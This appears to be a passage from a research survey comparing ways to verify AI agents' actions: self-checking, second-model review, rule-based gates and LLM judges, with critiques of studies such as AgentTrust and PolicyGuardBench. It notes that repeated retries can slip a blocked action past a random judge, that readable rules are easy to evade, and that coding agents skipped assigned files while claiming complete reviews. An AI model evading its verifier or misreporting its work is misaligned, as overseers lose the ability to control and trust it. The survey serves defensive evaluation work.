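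Starting a fresh conversation removes this effect of position, but not all of the shared error. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a test in which verifiers judged six models' wrong answers to medical questions about images, in a fresh context and with no information about which model had written each answer. Even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how hard each model's errors were to spot, a verifier was more likely to accept a wrong answer if the same model had produced it. Medical images are very different from shell commands, but the design isolates the second cause well. A model seems to have the same blind spots when it checks an answer as when it writes one, even without any record of having written it.

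### Whether a different model catches more

If a model has the same blind spots when reviewing its work as when writing it, a different model should catch some of the errors it misses. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them all and planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Song ran 900 review sessions under ten conditions and scored them with F1, which combines precision and recall.

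Claude scored 28.6% when it reviewed the document in a fresh session and 27.1% in the session that had produced it, which was not a statistically significant difference. Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reported a significant advantage for the fresh session, but that result came from only one of the three runs. Asking Claude to review a second time in the same session lowered the score to 21.7%, significantly worse than in a fresh session. GPT-5.4 scored about 32%, not significantly better than Claude in a fresh session. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 24% to 27%, so using a different model did not help when that model was a weaker reviewer.

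The small gap between reviews in the same session and in a fresh one seems to contradict Khullar and colleagues' findings. One likely reason is that Claude planted the errors in separate sessions. A model reviewing "its own" document was therefore mostly looking for errors it had not made while writing it, which resembles the condition in which Khullar and colleagues also found little bias.

Using a different model appears more helpful when two reviews are combined. One fresh Claude review found 56 of the 150 errors and missed 94. A second Claude review found only 8 of those 94, while a GPT-5.4 review found 29. Part of this difference is due to reviewer strength, since the second Claude review found at most 37 errors overall and the GPT-5.4 review found 64. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of using a different model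 from the benefit of using a better one.

Nor did Claude and GPT-5.4 make independent errors. If they had, the pair should have found about 96 errors:

*56/150 + 64/150 − (56/150 × 64/150) ≈ 64%, or 96 of 150*

They found 85. Song also cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who analyzed more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

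Using a different model as the reviewer also introduces new false alarms. Song attributed 9% of the other models' false alarms to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge, and most of those involved claims that a real tool or feature did not exist. An LLM judge could likewise block a valid command that is newer than its training data.

These numbers warrant some caution. Song is the only author, and nobody checked by hand the automatic matcher's decisions about which errors each review had found. Song also excluded one run because its records might not have been raw model output, and could not check the other same-model records against the original replies.

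### When self-checking helps

Research on self-correction has had mixed results. *Self-Refine* (2023) reported that a model's answers improved when it criticized and rewrote them. Huang and colleagues (2024) found that models often made their reasoning worse when they tried to correct it without outside feedback. A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), concluded that self-correction works in tasks where reliable external feedback is available. Some planning researchers argued that an external program should do all the verification.

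Newer agents can often get such feedback themselves by running commands. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents on TerminalBench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks. For each run, LLM judges located the point where the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then recreated that state and scored it with the benchmark's own tests, to compare the agent's later checks with the test results.

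Almost every agent checked its work after finishing a solution. On average, the checks caught 61% of wrong solutions and passed 90% of correct ones. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. Solutions that passed were correct only 52% of the time, probably because most of the first solutions were wrong. Agents repaired only about half of the errors they found.

Even so, the share of correct solutions rose by 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final answer. This is the strongest result here in favor of self-checking, although the gain includes any other work the agents did in between. It also applies to finished solutions, not single actions before they run. An agent can run a test script repeatedly, but it can't try out a cancellation to see whether the airline's policy allows it.

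An action verifier can still look things up. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains why a check by the same model with the same tools can add information. The verifier can focus on finding evidence about one claim, while the agent had to complete a whole task. In the airline case, the verifier could open the booking record and read the date. It can also compare several attempts at the same task and investigate where they differ, or follow a checklist that people wrote after earlier failures.

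More evidence helps only if the model detects the errors in it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which researchers made tools fail on purpose. Agents flagged the problem in 91% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. In another test it cites, coding agents skipped some of the files they were asked to review in 68% of runs. In most of those runs, they claimed a complete review or did not mention the skipped files. A harness that relies on self-verification should therefore record which files or database entries the agent opened.

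Training can make models better at checking. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained small models to judge their own solutions to reasoning problems, which also made them better at judging other models' solutions. Luo and colleagues let a stronger model take over once a weaker one had a complete solution, and then trained the weaker model on the checks and repairs that followed. The three models they trained solved 10 to 17 percentage points more tasks, though some of that gain came from better first solutions rather than better checking.

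### What GuardAgent gains from running code

Xiang and colleagues tested GuardAgent on two sets of examples. In one, an agent answers 316 questions from hospital records, and the rules limit which databases physicians, nurses and administrators may use. In the other, an agent carries out 200 web tasks under six rules, such as a ban on renting a car without a driver's license. About half of the examples in each set break a rule.

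The table shows three ways of applying the rules with GPT-4. In the top row, the researchers put the rules in the agent's own instructions and told it to refuse violations, which is close to self-verification in the same context. The rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Check | Hospital: miss rate | Hospital: false alarm rate | Web: miss rate | Web: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
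| Rules in the agent's own instructions | 9% | 29% | 42% | 3% |
| Separate LLM judge | 0% | 5% | 35% | 0% |
| GuardAgent | 2% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

Separating the check from the agent helped on both sets. The rules in the agent's instructions also interfered with its work, and it correctly answered only 3% of the hospital questions it was allowed to answer.

Writing and running code made a clear difference on the web tasks. On the hospital questions, it only replaced 8 false alarms with 4 misses. In one case, a model judging without code wrongly added the diagnosis database to the list that nurses may use, then approved the request. GuardAgent avoided this error by putting the permissions into code. With GPT-4, GuardAgent's failures were concentrated in the rule about films, music and videos, which it did not recognize as applying to the task. Exact code can't fix such errors because the model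 makes them before the code runs.

The test favored code in some ways. Every rule is decidable once the verifier knows what the task involves, and the researchers supplied the functions `CheckAccess` and `CheckRules` along with worked examples. Without the relevant functions and code examples, GuardAgent's accuracy on the hospital questions fell from 98.7% to 90.8%, below the plain judge's 97.5%.

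The paper also reports that GuardAgent never interfered with a permitted task, but its precision and recall figures imply that GuardAgent with Llama 3.3 blocked about 8 of the 100 permitted web tasks.

Llama Guard 3 missed 97% of violations on the hospital questions and 98% on the web tasks. These results are poor evidence against trained guards in general, because the model's developers trained it to find harmful content, which doesn't include violations such as a nurse's request for a diagnosis.

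### VerAct and the case for separating proposal from checking

The most negative result for language-model verifiers is in Nguyen's *VerAct*, listed for the 2026 ICLR conference. In VerAct, a language model proposes actions and a symbolic checker approves them. According to the abstract, it succeeded in 80.1% of cases with no violations, in an evaluation of 28,080 episodes with four language models. Nguyen reports that verification by language models "degrades performance by 41%", and attributes 62.9% of the problem to confusion about time and 33.5% to arithmetic errors.

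The abstract does not define the 41%. It could be a fall in completed tasks, safe completions or verdict accuracy, and it could be a relative change or a difference in percentage points. For example, a fall in success from 80% to 39% is a drop of 41 percentage points but a relative drop of 51%.

The examples in the abstract are medication limits, financial thresholds and steps that must come before others. Checking these means adding, comparing or ordering recorded events, which fixed code does exactly if its rules are written correctly. Language models are known to be less reliable at this. If the other tasks are similar, the experiment shows that decidable clauses belong in code, but it gives little evidence about clauses that require interpretation. If VerAct counts violations with the same rules it enforces, the zero violations also have the same limitation as Agent-C's and Soteria's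 perfect scores.

VerAct's abstract reports a success rate of only 15.4% for "code-generation guardrails", although GuardAgent, one such guardrail, was right about 90% of the time or more with GPT-4. The figures need not conflict, because GuardAgent's figure is for single verdicts and an episode may contain many. A verifier that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would make no mistakes in only 15% of 18-action episodes.

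A much smaller experiment also favors fixed code. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) built an agent in which each verifier has a deterministic gate and an optional LLM judge. In their pilot study, the gates produced eight of the nine corrections.

### Judgments that rules cannot make

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent proposes to delete a large folder of old experiment results. Fixed code can check the folder's size, its age and whether a backup exists, but not whether the user would consider the results clutter. A language model might take into account her comment an hour ago that she is still writing up the experiment. A gate could stop every deletion and ask her, but that brings back the approval prompts. Claude Code's auto mode uses its LLM judge for decisions of this kind.

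There is little controlled evidence on how well models make these judgments. Khullar and colleagues' tests include 200 computer-use scenarios. Half are phishing or scam emails, and the rest are fake support calls, malware pop-ups and genuine system notices. It would be hard to write a fixed rule that separates a genuine notice from a good imitation. But the study measured how a model's ratings shifted when the action appeared to be its own, so it doesn't provide miss and false alarm rates for these scenarios.

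Several systems divide the work between code and models. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, which turns a policy into code that checks recorded facts and the answers to structured questions about the conversation. A decision model answers the questions without writing any text, and the system uses the probability of each answer. In tests with eleven agents, the gains were consistent on telephone-support tasks and general tool use, but mixed on airline tasks. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) proposes the same division for checking generated reports, and claims formal guarantees only for the symbolic part. Dividing the work this way at least lets code, rather than a language model, compare dates and add up payments.

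### Repeated checks and changes of wording

Unlike a rule-based checker, a language model may give different verdicts on the same inputs, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. In Song's experiment, Claude reviewed the same 30 documents three times in fresh sessions and found 56, 37 and 29 of the planted errors. The best run found nearly twice as many errors as the worst, so a comparison based on only one run could have been misleading. Xiang and colleagues set their models' "temperature" to zero, which makes a model choose the most probable next word and removes most of this variation.

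Randomness matters more when an agent can try again after a block. If a judge misses a given violation 20% of the time and each attempt is independent, an agent that proposes the same action five times has a 67% chance of getting it through:

*1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67*

Real verdicts on the same action are probably correlated, so the true figure should be lower. A harness can avoid the problem by recording blocked actions, at least when the agent repeats them exactly.

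Combining several verdicts does not necessarily help. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tested this on reasoning problems with nine verdicts at each round. Depending on the setting, the model revised its answer if any verdict was negative, if most were, or only if all were. Over repeated rounds, self-correction mostly broke more answers than it fixed. Requiring more negative verdicts reduces false alarms but misses more errors. If each verdict had a 5% false alarm rate and errors were independent, acting on any negative verdict would produce a false alarm on 37% of correct answers.

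Changes of wording have had less consistent effects. Khullar and colleagues tried baseline prompts such as "judge this fairly" and "another model wrote this", and the ratings barely changed. Telling the model outright that it had written the code typically changed the ratings by less than half a point out of ten. Moving the code into the model's own turn changed them much more. In *Self-Correction Bench*, though, adding a single word such as "But" or "However" after an error made models correct more of their own mistakes.

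## Tests on fixed sets of labelled commands and plans

The simplest way to compare verifiers is to have each one judge the same list of actions and count how often it disagrees with the labels. The actions are never executed, and no agent reacts to a block. Such a test needs few resources and is repeatable, and no verifier can look better because an agent happened to propose easier actions to it. But the results depend heavily on where the actions came from and who decided the labels. In several of the studies below, the people who built the verifier also built the test.

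### Invalid shell commands

In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a rule-based checker on 9,930 shell commands for 482 programs. The checker checks only whether a command is well formed and can run, not whether anyone should run it, so it would pass `rm -rf ~`, which deletes the user's home directory.

Of these commands, 1,986 are valid examples from tldr, a collection of short usage guides written by people. Althoubi made the other 7,944 by introducing four kinds of error into commands, in equal numbers: a nonexistent program, broken syntax, an invalid long option (such as `--recursve`) and an invalid short option (such as `-Q`).

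The checker first runs `bash -n`, the shell's own parser, to find syntax errors without executing anything. It then runs `which` to see whether the program is installed. Finally, it compares each option with a list extracted from the program's help text and manual. If it couldn't extract any options for a program, it abstains and lets the command through.

| Setting | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision |
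|---|---|---|---|
| Program check only | 25.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Syntax and program checks | 50.0% | 0% | 100% |
| All checks, long options only | 73.5% | 2.3% | 99.2% |
| All checks | 95.8% | 10.0% | 97.5% |
| All checks, abstaining on ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% | 98.2% |

The median check took 2.55 milliseconds, not counting a delay of up to a few seconds the first time the checker handled a program, while it built that program's option list. All 198 false alarms came from real options that the extraction had missed.

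The second row shows 50% because two of the four equal groups contain exactly the errors that the syntax and program checks detect, and those checks detected all of them. The checker caught 91.6% of the invalid options, but the syntax and program checks would catch almost nothing if an agent made only that kind of mistake.

The labels for options do not seem independent of the verifier, although Althoubi describes the labels as independent. An option counted as invalid if it was missing from a list extracted from the program's help text and manual. The checker's list came from the same sources, so an invented option missing from one list will also be missing from the other. The checker missed 8.4% of the invalid options, close to the 8.9% of programs for which it had no list and abstained. The study also used `bash -n` and `which` first to confirm the labels and then to make the checks. The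 recall figures therefore show mainly that the software works as designed. The false alarm rate for options is more informative, because people wrote the valid commands without the checker in mind.

The last row of the table shows the effect of abstaining on options with one dash and several letters. These are ambiguous, since many programs read `-rn` as `-r` and `-n` together while others treat such a string as a single option. Abstaining removed 59 of the 198 false alarms without lowering recall, but recall could not have fallen, because none of the errors that Althoubi injected had this form. The paper calls the change "lossless by construction", which is true of the benchmark but not of agents, since an agent could type `-recursive` instead of `--recursive`. If 10% of the invalid commands had contained errors like that, recall would have fallen to about 86%.

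The precision figures are also misleading, because 80% of the commands are invalid. A checker that blocked everything would have a precision of 80% and a recall of 100%. Its F1 score of 0.89 would beat the 0.84 of the setting that checks only long options. Agents presumably make far fewer errors than this. Althoubi collected 42 commands from a Claude model, and all were valid, although that is too few to estimate a rate. If 1% of commands were invalid, the full checker's precision would be:

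*(0.01 × 0.958) / (0.01 × 0.958 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 9%*

About ten of every eleven blocks would be false alarms. Abstaining on the ambiguous options would raise precision only to 12%. Althoubi's proposed gate avoids most of this problem because it blocks a command only when it fails the syntax or program check, and just warns about a suspicious option. But a command with broken syntax or a missing program would usually fail anyway, with an error message the agent can read.

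Althoubi's second experiment covers errors that produce no message, using 640 edits to 224 Python files. Althoubi first decided what each edited file should look like, then wrote the same edit in several formats and altered the original file by shifting lines or changing the indentation. The correct result therefore doesn't depend on any checker, which makes these labels much better than the ones for shell options.

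After a one-line shift, edits that used line numbers changed the wrong lines in 99.1% of trials without raising an error. Edits that quoted the exact code to be replaced never silently changed the wrong lines, but they succeeded in only 18% of the disturbed trials. Looser matching succeeded in 98% and silently changed the wrong place in the other 2%. A stricter version, which refuses an edit when two places in the file match almost equally well, made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it succeeded on only 51% of disturbed single edits. Refusing uncertain edits reduces misses but adds false alarms, as it does for commands.

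Neither experiment included a language model, so they measure what fixed code can do and leave the comparison with an LLM judge open.

### Plans translated for a model checker

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025), from J.P. Morgan, directly compares a language model's own verdict with that of a formal tool. It uses plans from PlanBench, a benchmark of planning problems written in ordinary English. Each item describes a starting situation, the available actions, a goal and a plan, and the verifier has to decide whether the plan is valid.

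In one condition, GPT-4o or GPT-5 simply gave a verdict. In the other, the same model translated the item into code for NuSMV, a model checker, in four steps:

1. Each fact about the world becomes a variable that is true or false.
2. The starting situation sets the initial values.
3. Each action becomes a rule that changes some variables if its preconditions are true.
4. A counter runs the actions in the order of the plan.

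The model also wrote the goal in temporal logic as *F(goal)*, meaning the goal is eventually true. NuSMV then searched for a run of the plan that never reaches the goal. If the translation contained a syntax error, the result was "unknown".

Ramani and colleagues left the unknown results out of their accuracy figures. Their precision and recall figures imply that about 57.6% of the plans were valid. The last two columns below come from using that share to calculate accuracy with the unknowns included.

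| Model and method | Unknown | Accuracy, unknowns left out | Accuracy, unknown = valid | Accuracy, unknown = invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct verdict | 0% | 80.4% | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4o, translation and NuSMV | 34.6% | 52.1% | 55.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5, direct verdict | 0% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5, translation and NuSMV | 6.9% | 95.9% | 93.0% | 92.4% |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 both did better when they judged the plans directly than when they were used with a model checker. With GPT-4o, the model-checking method scored below the 57.6% that calling every plan valid would achieve. The method did better with GPT-5 but took three times as long as a direct verdict.

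For GPT-5, the treatment of unknown results hardly changes the accuracy, but it greatly changes the balance between the two kinds of error. If a harness ran every plan with an unknown result, it would let through about 8.2% of the invalid plans and stop 6.2% of the valid ones. If it refused those plans, it would let through only 0.7% of the invalid plans but stop 12.6% of the valid ones. GPT-5's direct verdicts were better than either option, and would let through about 0.5% of the invalid plans and stop about 0.3% of the valid ones.

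This poor result comes from the translation, not the model checking. NuSMV checks whatever model it receives, and the language model wrote a new one for every plan. Ramani and colleagues found cases in which GPT-5's code passed the check but did not fully reflect the plan. A wrong translation is worse than a syntax error, which produces an "unknown", because it produces a definite verdict about a different plan. If a person had written and tested the rules of each planning problem once, the language model would have had to translate only the plan, which is much easier.

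GPT-5's near-perfect direct score also calls for caution. PlanBench dates from 2023, so the model may have seen similar problems in training. The test items also include every relevant fact, whereas an agent's verifier often has to find the facts first.

### Rules and a judge on AgentTrust's scenarios

*AgentTrust* compares a rule engine, an LLM judge and a hybrid on actions that might be harmful, such as shell commands, network requests and reads of files that hold passwords. Its main test has 300 scenarios, 50 in each of six categories. Chenglin Yang, the paper's only author, used a written rubric to label 133 scenarios "allow", 38 "warn" and 129 "block". Yang also tested the verifiers on a second set of 630.

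| Verifier | Accuracy (300) | False alarms (300) | Misses (300) | Accuracy (630) | False alarms (630) | Misses (630) | Median time (300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 95.0% | 2.3% | 5.4% | 95.4% | 2.1% | 6.4% | 1.7 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 82.3% | 7.5% | 2.3% | 85.1% | 3.2% | 1.7% | 1,345 ms |
| Rules, then judge | 88.0% | 9.0% | 0.8% | 90.5% | 4.8% | 0.3% | 1,461 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails | 44.7% | 96.2% | 0% | 55.1% | 98.4% | 0% | 3,558 ms |
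| 50 simple patterns | 49.3% | 0% | 88.4% | 37.9% | 0% | 85.2% | 0.05 ms |

The judge's accuracy is 82%, although its error rates of 7.5% on permissible actions and 2.3% on dangerous ones would suggest about 95%. The gap arises because accuracy here means choosing the exact label. A verifier can answer "allow", "warn", "block" or "review" (which passes the action to a person). The false alarm and miss rates cover only actions labeled "allow" and "block", respectively, so a wrong verdict on an action labeled "warn" lowers accuracy without affecting either rate. Answering "review" for a dangerous action has the same effect, since the paper does not count that as a miss.

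The judge gave 53 wrong verdicts on the 300 scenarios, including 10 false alarms and 3 misses. Only 38 actions were labeled "warn", so at least 2 of the other 40 errors were dangerous actions that the judge sent for review. The rule engine gave 15 wrong verdicts, including 3 false alarms and 7 misses.

The rules have much higher published accuracy on both sets, but most of the difference disappears when we count only the actions labeled "allow" or "block" and use the paper's definitions of the two errors. On the 300 scenarios, the rules classified about 96.2% of these actions correctly, and the judge and the hybrid each classified about 95.0% correctly. On the 630 scenarios, the rules came last with about 95.1%, behind the hybrid with 98.1% and the judge with 97.7%.

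The paper counts any verdict other than "allow" on a permissible action as a false alarm. This includes "warn", which still lets the action run, so some of the judge's false alarms may not have blocked anything.

By the paper's own figures, the judge missed fewer dangerous actions than the rules on both sets, although the paper claims that the rules beat the judge on every measure. On the smaller set, the judge missed 3 and the rules missed 7, which are too few to support a firm conclusion. The larger set gives better evidence, with about 6 misses by the judge and 22 by the rules.

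The comparison also favors the rules because Yang wrote the 300 scenarios and used them to develop the rule engine. An early version with 22 rules scored 44.3% on them, and the next version, with 68 rules, scored 94.0%. For the 630 scenarios, Yang froze the rules first, but then added a rule whenever a scenario exposed a gap and kept that scenario in the test. Yang discloses this and doesn't claim that the second set was unseen. The judge wasn't prepared in this way. The 50 simple patterns give some idea of what rules achieve without such preparation, although they are also a much smaller set of rules.

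NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's framework for controlling chatbots, also used DeepSeek-V3 in this test, but with a different prompt and a yes-or-no question about safety. It flagged 96% of the permissible actions, while the plain judge flagged 7.5%. Since the same language model produced both results, neither represents LLM judges in general.

### The same rules on unfamiliar actions

The second version of *AgentTrust*, from June 2026, adds a test set that its rules were not prepared for, covering areas such as cloud permissions, databases and software packages. A language model helped write the items, and a second person labeled them without seeing the original labels. The two sets of labels agreed on 193 of 224 items, and the final set has 189. Dropping the disagreements makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the actions that people are unsure about, so the set is probably easier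 than real work.

Here the rules' accuracy fell to 48.1%, while four judges from two providers scored between 83.6% and 85.2%. Yang then used separate development data to write extra rules for cloud systems, and the rules' accuracy rose to about 56%. The gain came entirely from threats that can be recognized from their text, such as a command that makes stored files public. The extra rules made no difference for databases, monitoring tools or software packages.

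*AgentTrust* goes too far when it concludes that, because a harmless action and a harmful one look the same, rules cannot handle threats of this second kind "by construction". A command that sends usage statistics to the company's server, for instance, resembles one that sends stolen data to an attacker, but usually something differs, such as the destination. If the two commands were identical, a judge that read only the commands could not tell them apart either. A rule that matches patterns in the text can't tell whether a destination belongs to the company, but a gate with a list of approved servers could. The result shows the limits of pattern matching, but it is much weaker evidence about other rule-based checks, such as gates that read a database or a configuration.

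Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, later combined all three sets into 1,119 items and tested more recent judges: GPT-5.5 and three sizes of Claude, up to Opus 5. The judges saw each action but not its human-written description. In 126 of the 560 dangerous items, the description contained a word that gave the answer away, so a judge that read those descriptions could have scored well without understanding the action.

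The purpose was to find out whether different verifiers miss the same actions. Designers often combine verifiers on the assumption that their errors are independent. Yang found that this roughly holds for one kind of pair and not for the other:

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Expected together if independent | Observed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
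| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

To compare such results, Yang calculates how many independent verifiers would give the observed joint miss rate. The formula is *ln P / ln g*, where *P* is the joint miss rate and *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. The result is about 2.1 for the first pair and 1.3 for the second, so the second judge in the latter pair added about a third of an independent verifier. This agrees with Song's finding that Claude and GPT-5.4 often overlook the same planted errors. It doesn't prove that the models share a flaw, since some items may be hard for every judge, and Yang could not separate the two explanations.

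The result also shows why a verifier's score alone can be a poor guide to its value in a hybrid. The extra cloud rules reduced the rule engine's misses by a fifth, but they added nothing to any combination of three judges, because every such combination already caught all the additional actions.

The way Yang counted "review" verdicts mattered as much here as in the plan study. GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for review. For each of the four possible three-judge combinations, Yang counted how many of the judges' misses the rules would catch and how many the fourth judge would catch. When "review" counted as a catch, the rules added 31 catches across the four combinations and the fourth judge added 21. When it counted as a miss, the rules added 86 and the fourth judge 22. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on this choice. Counting "review" as a catch makes sense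 if someone is available to review the actions, which is probably not the case for an agent running overnight.

One author wrote the rules and most of the items, and nobody in the experiment tried to evade the verifiers. The rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in the unfamiliar set. Someone who could read the rules would presumably find it easy to write an action that none of them match.

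### Trained guards and PolicyGuardBench

The tests described so far use general language models as judges. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small model as a judge and built a much larger set, PolicyGuardBench, to train and test it. Each of its 59,997 items pairs a policy with a record of what a web agent did, such as clicking a link or filling in a form. The pairs use only 733 different records and 2,195 policies, so each appears many times. In about 42% of the pairs, the agent's actions violate the policy.

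GPT-4o drafted the policies from the records, and gpt-oss-120B produced most of the labels by imitating a sample that people had labeled. When people later checked 287 pairs, they agreed with 89.8% of the labels. The test has 12,000 pairs, and none of its records appear in the training data.

| Model | Accuracy | Time per item |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 90.5% | 305 ms |
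| PolicyGuard-4B (trained for this task) | 90.1% | 22.5 ms |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.8% | 1,238 ms |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 89.6% | 51 ms |
| Qwen3-4B (similar to PolicyGuard before training) | 69.0% | 26 ms |
| Llama Guard 2 | 57.5% | 40 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 42.5% | 165 ms |

Training raised the accuracy of a four-billion-parameter model from 69% to 90%, and it ran far faster than the large models. The top four rows can't be reliably ranked, though, because their accuracies differ by less than one percentage point, while people disagreed with about one label in ten. A model that followed every policy perfectly might well score about 90% here too. PolicyGuard-4B was also trained on labels made by the same process as the test labels, so it may have picked up some of the labeling model's mistakes, which the test would count as correct.

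Llama Guard 3 seems to have flagged nearly everything, since its accuracy almost exactly matches the share of violations and its F1 score of 0.60 is what a model would get by flagging every case. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, however, it had let nearly every violation through. These opposite failures suggest that Llama Guard 3's verdicts had little to do with the policies. Llama Guard 2, by contrast, flagged almost nothing in the present test.

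Accuracy again does not show how unevenly the errors are split between misses and false alarms. Wen and colleagues analysed 1,091 mistakes by PolicyGuard-4B and found that 90.3% were misses. If the test set has the same share of violations as the whole dataset, the guard missed about 19% of violations and raised false alarms on 1.5% of the permissible records. The misses often involved rules about several actions together, such as a spending limit, or differences that the text barely shows, such as that between clicking on a text box and typing in it.

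Most of these items are records of finished work, which an audit could check equally well, but an action verifier has only the beginning of a task to judge. Wen and colleagues therefore shortened the records of violations to their first one to five steps and relabeled them. PolicyGuard-4B did best with the least information, scoring 91.0% after one step and 81.9% after five. They suggest that the first action often reveals where the agent is heading and that later harmless steps add noise. A simpler explanation is that few records contain a violation after one step, so a model can score well by rarely reporting any. Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, which seldom reported violations in the main test, scored 90.9% after one step and 56.9% after five.

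The frontier models in this test are now old. One newer set, *SafePyramid* (2026), tests recent general models at their highest reasoning settings alongside five guards that accept custom policies, including DynaGuard. Two versions of one guard, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, did much better when they were given the relevant rules already organized than when they had to work through the full policy. A guard's score can therefore depend on how much of the work of organizing the rules someone has already done, which is easy to overlook when comparing it with a gate whose programmer did all of that work.

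*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) evaluates a guard on 1,709 recorded tool calls from 114 agent runs. The guard checks every call, and the same model reviews each suspected violation before confirming it. But the labels apply to whole runs, so one wrongly flagged call makes a compliant run count as a false alarm. Runs average 15 calls, so a 1% false alarm rate per call would produce false alarms on about 14% of compliant runs if the errors were independent. Rates from this set are therefore not comparable with rates from a set that labels single actions.

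Newer datasets don't always have better labels, either. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared the official results of 496 tool-use tasks with expert judgments and found that they disagreed on 18.5%. Both fixed code and language models had produced some of the wrong results.

### What a fixed list leaves out

A list of separate actions can't test how well a verifier keeps track of earlier ones. AgentTrust includes a component that looks for dangerous sequences of steps that may each look harmless alone, such as reading a file of passwords, encoding it and sending it to another server. When Yang switched this component off, the accuracy and miss rate did not change on either the 300 or the 630 scenarios, because the test cleared the history before each one. The paper rightly treats this as a gap in the test. The same kind of test couldn't evaluate a gate that has to keep track of whether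 a customer confirmed.

A fixed list of labelled actions also can't easily include something the agent failed to do. If an agent doesn't look up a booking before answering a customer, there is no proposed action to label. One check in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) tests whether the agent skipped a tool it should have used.

Self-verification is also hard to test this way, because the items usually come from people or another model. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that a model with a low miss rate on such items may have a higher one on its own mistakes.

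The main limitation of a fixed set of labelled actions is that it doesn't change in response to the verifier's decisions. A blocked agent may go on to propose actions that aren't in the set. When Wen and colleagues attached PolicyGuard-4B to a running web agent, it blocked 72% of the violating actions, but the share of tasks the agent completed within the policy rose only from 10.2% to 16.3%.

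## Turning written policies into checks

A rule-based or formal checker enforces a specification, which someone must first derive from the written policy. For each clause, they have to decide whether fixed code can check compliance and, if so, what rule to write. Language models increasingly do both jobs, and a few studies have examined their mistakes.

### Deciding which clauses code can settle

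Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgment. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) uses this example to describe two routing errors.

Over-claiming means giving code a condition that needs judgment. For example, a program that searches for the word "conflict" might pass every disclosure containing it, and nobody would notice, because a wrong "allow" looks the same as a right one. Under-claiming means giving a language model a condition that code could settle. The firm then pays for a model call to compare two dates, but that cost appears on its bill.

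Published systems contain examples of over-claiming. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which presents an LLM judge unrelated to Wen and colleagues' PolicyGuard-4B, reports that a rival system, PCAS, interprets customers' messages by searching them for words on a fixed list, so it does not recognize messages that use other words. *NOMOS* describes a rule that counts a change as requested if the user's messages contain a verb such as "update" or "pay". The rule refused a legitimate request to "add an event" because the request contained none of its verbs. It also allowed a calendar entry that an attacker had ordered, because the user had asked the agent to send an email. Rhodes counts only missed violations as a harm of over-claiming, but this rule also caused a false alarm.

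Rhodes tested whether language models can make the routing decision themselves. The test used 832 conditions from six sources: the EU AI Act, guidance from the US brokerage regulator FINRA, the rules of a deployed credit agent, a synthetic set, and two existing benchmarks that supplied clear cases. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 each labeled every condition as decidable or as needing judgment. Repeats with different instructions and wordings brought the total to about 22,000 labels.

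Rhodes measures how far two models agree with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

A kappa of 1 means two models agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more than chance would produce. On the clear cases, kappa was between 0.92 and 0.99 for every pair of models. On the 231 conditions from the AI Act and FINRA, it fell to between 0.20 and 0.50.

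GPT-4o and Llama disagreed the most. GPT-4o called 41 of the 231 conditions decidable, while Llama called 145 decidable. They gave the same label to 53% of the conditions, compared with about 42% expected by chance (kappa = 0.20). But Llama also called 39 of GPT-4o's 41 conditions decidable. This suggests that the two models rank the conditions similarly by how mechanical they are, but that GPT-4o applies a much stricter threshold. Rhodes acknowledges that most pairs of models agreed about as often as they could, given how many conditions each model called decidable.

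A developer could correct for this if each model always erred in the same direction, but the direction depends on the text. The table shows the share of conditions each model misrouted, with some rates calculated from the published precision and coverage.

| Model | Regulation: judgment sent to code | Regulation: decidable sent to a judge | Agent's rules: judgment sent to code |
|---|---|---|---|
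| Llama 3.1 | 37% | 24% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |

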